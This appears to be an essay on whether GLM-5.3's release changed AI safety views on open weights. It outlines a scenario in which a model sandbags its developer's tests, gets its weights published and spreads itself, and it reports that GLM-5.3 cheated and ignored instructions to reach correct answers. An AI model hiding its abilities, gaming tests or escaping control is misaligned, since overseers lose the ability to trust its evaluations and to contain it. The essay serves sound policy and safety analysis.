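Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much any open model, including GLM-5.3, speeds up AI research. The detailed autumn results are about hacking, which overlaps with programming but doesn't require choosing good research questions or interpreting experiments. The judgement by danielms that open models can't yet start a cycle of self-improvement is sensible, but it isn't a measurement.

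Open models are unlikely to be the first to cross the research threshold. In October the eight highest-ranked models on a widely used index of general ability were all closed, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). If a closed model crosses the threshold, open ones may follow within months. Those months would be the time to decide whether to publish the open models, but a government that only then began writing a law would probably be too late.

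The evidence on replication is also incomplete. GLM-5.3 has some of the necessary skills, since it can build exploits and sometimes complete an attack with several stages. But after breaking into a computer, it would also have to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights, find suitable hardware and keep running after someone noticed. The published hacking results neither show that it can do all this nor rule it out.

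Greenblatt guessed that companies and governments would not want to publish models above his thresholds, but he acknowledged two exceptions. They might underestimate what a model can do, or a company might profit from giving away very capable models because this increases demand for something else it sells. Nvidia has that incentive because it sells chips. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 doesn't directly test his guess, because nobody has shown that the model is above either threshold. But Z.ai knew that the model was unusually good at hacking and still delayed the release by only two weeks.

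### A model that hides its abilities

A commenter under Greenblatt's post described how a release at current levels could still end in extinction. A powerful model deliberately does badly on its developer's tests, which is called sandbagging. The developer believes the results and publishes the weights, and the model starts to spread by itself. The commenter thought a truly dangerous model could easily hide its abilities because the tests were so poor.

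This danger requires four steps. The model must have abilities its developer doesn't know about, have goals that lead it to hide them, and fool every tester, and its copies must then survive outside. If someone gives each step a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is one in 10,000. Anyone who expects AI systems to develop dangerous goals will give higher numbers, and the steps are not independent, because a model able to fool its testers is also more likely to survive outside. Multiplying the chances still shows why this danger can be worth worrying about without being likely for any particular model.

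A company that discovers its closed model has been sandbagging (hiding abilities during testing) can stop running it, but it can't recall weights it has already published. On the other hand, outsiders with the weights can fine-tune a model or examine its activations, so they may find abilities that its developer missed. A developer can get most of that benefit before release by giving outside researchers supervised access to the weights.

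Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 give another reason not to trust scores too much. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions and cheated to reach some correct answers. Unlike sandbagging, cheating makes a model look better than it is. It is unwelcome in a model that people will run without supervision, and a tester who reads only the final answers would miss it.

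For loss of control, it is reasonable to tolerate today's open models as long as nobody has good evidence that they are near the threshold for either research speed-up or replication. The case for tolerance would be more convincing if anyone were measuring how close they are. A safety group could ask for public tests of both capabilities before each major open release without opposing open weights in general.

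### Did anyone's position harden?

If GLM-5.3 had made the AI safety community favor restraint again, some of its members would probably have asked for limits on open weights in September or October. Anthropic came closest to doing so. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking abilities available to attackers, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. But Amodei had already asked for mandatory tests of open models in July, so their study added evidence for a position he already held.

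OpenAI's tone changed more. It signed the technology industry's letter supporting open weights in July, but on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with hacking skills at or near the frontier. Z.ai had just promised to give away something close to what OpenAI sells, so his warning is poor evidence of what safety researchers thought.

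Lambert complained on 6 October about a "new wave of open-weight fear mongering", which suggests that he, at least, heard more alarm than before. But the examples of exaggeration he later quoted dated from April and were about Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, a prediction Lambert considered closer to reasonable. So people were already alarmed before GLM-5.3 existed.

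Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 case for restraint, also commented in October. She said that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. In 2024 she had doubted that open models do much to spread power. She may only have been describing other people's best argument, but it would have been an odd time to do so if GLM-5.3 had pushed her back towards restraint. In November danielms was still telling LessWrong readers that open weights were not the immediate problem.

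These examples cover only a few people, and organisations may have changed their minds without announcing it. The clearest documented shift is Lambert's, and he had supported open models all along.
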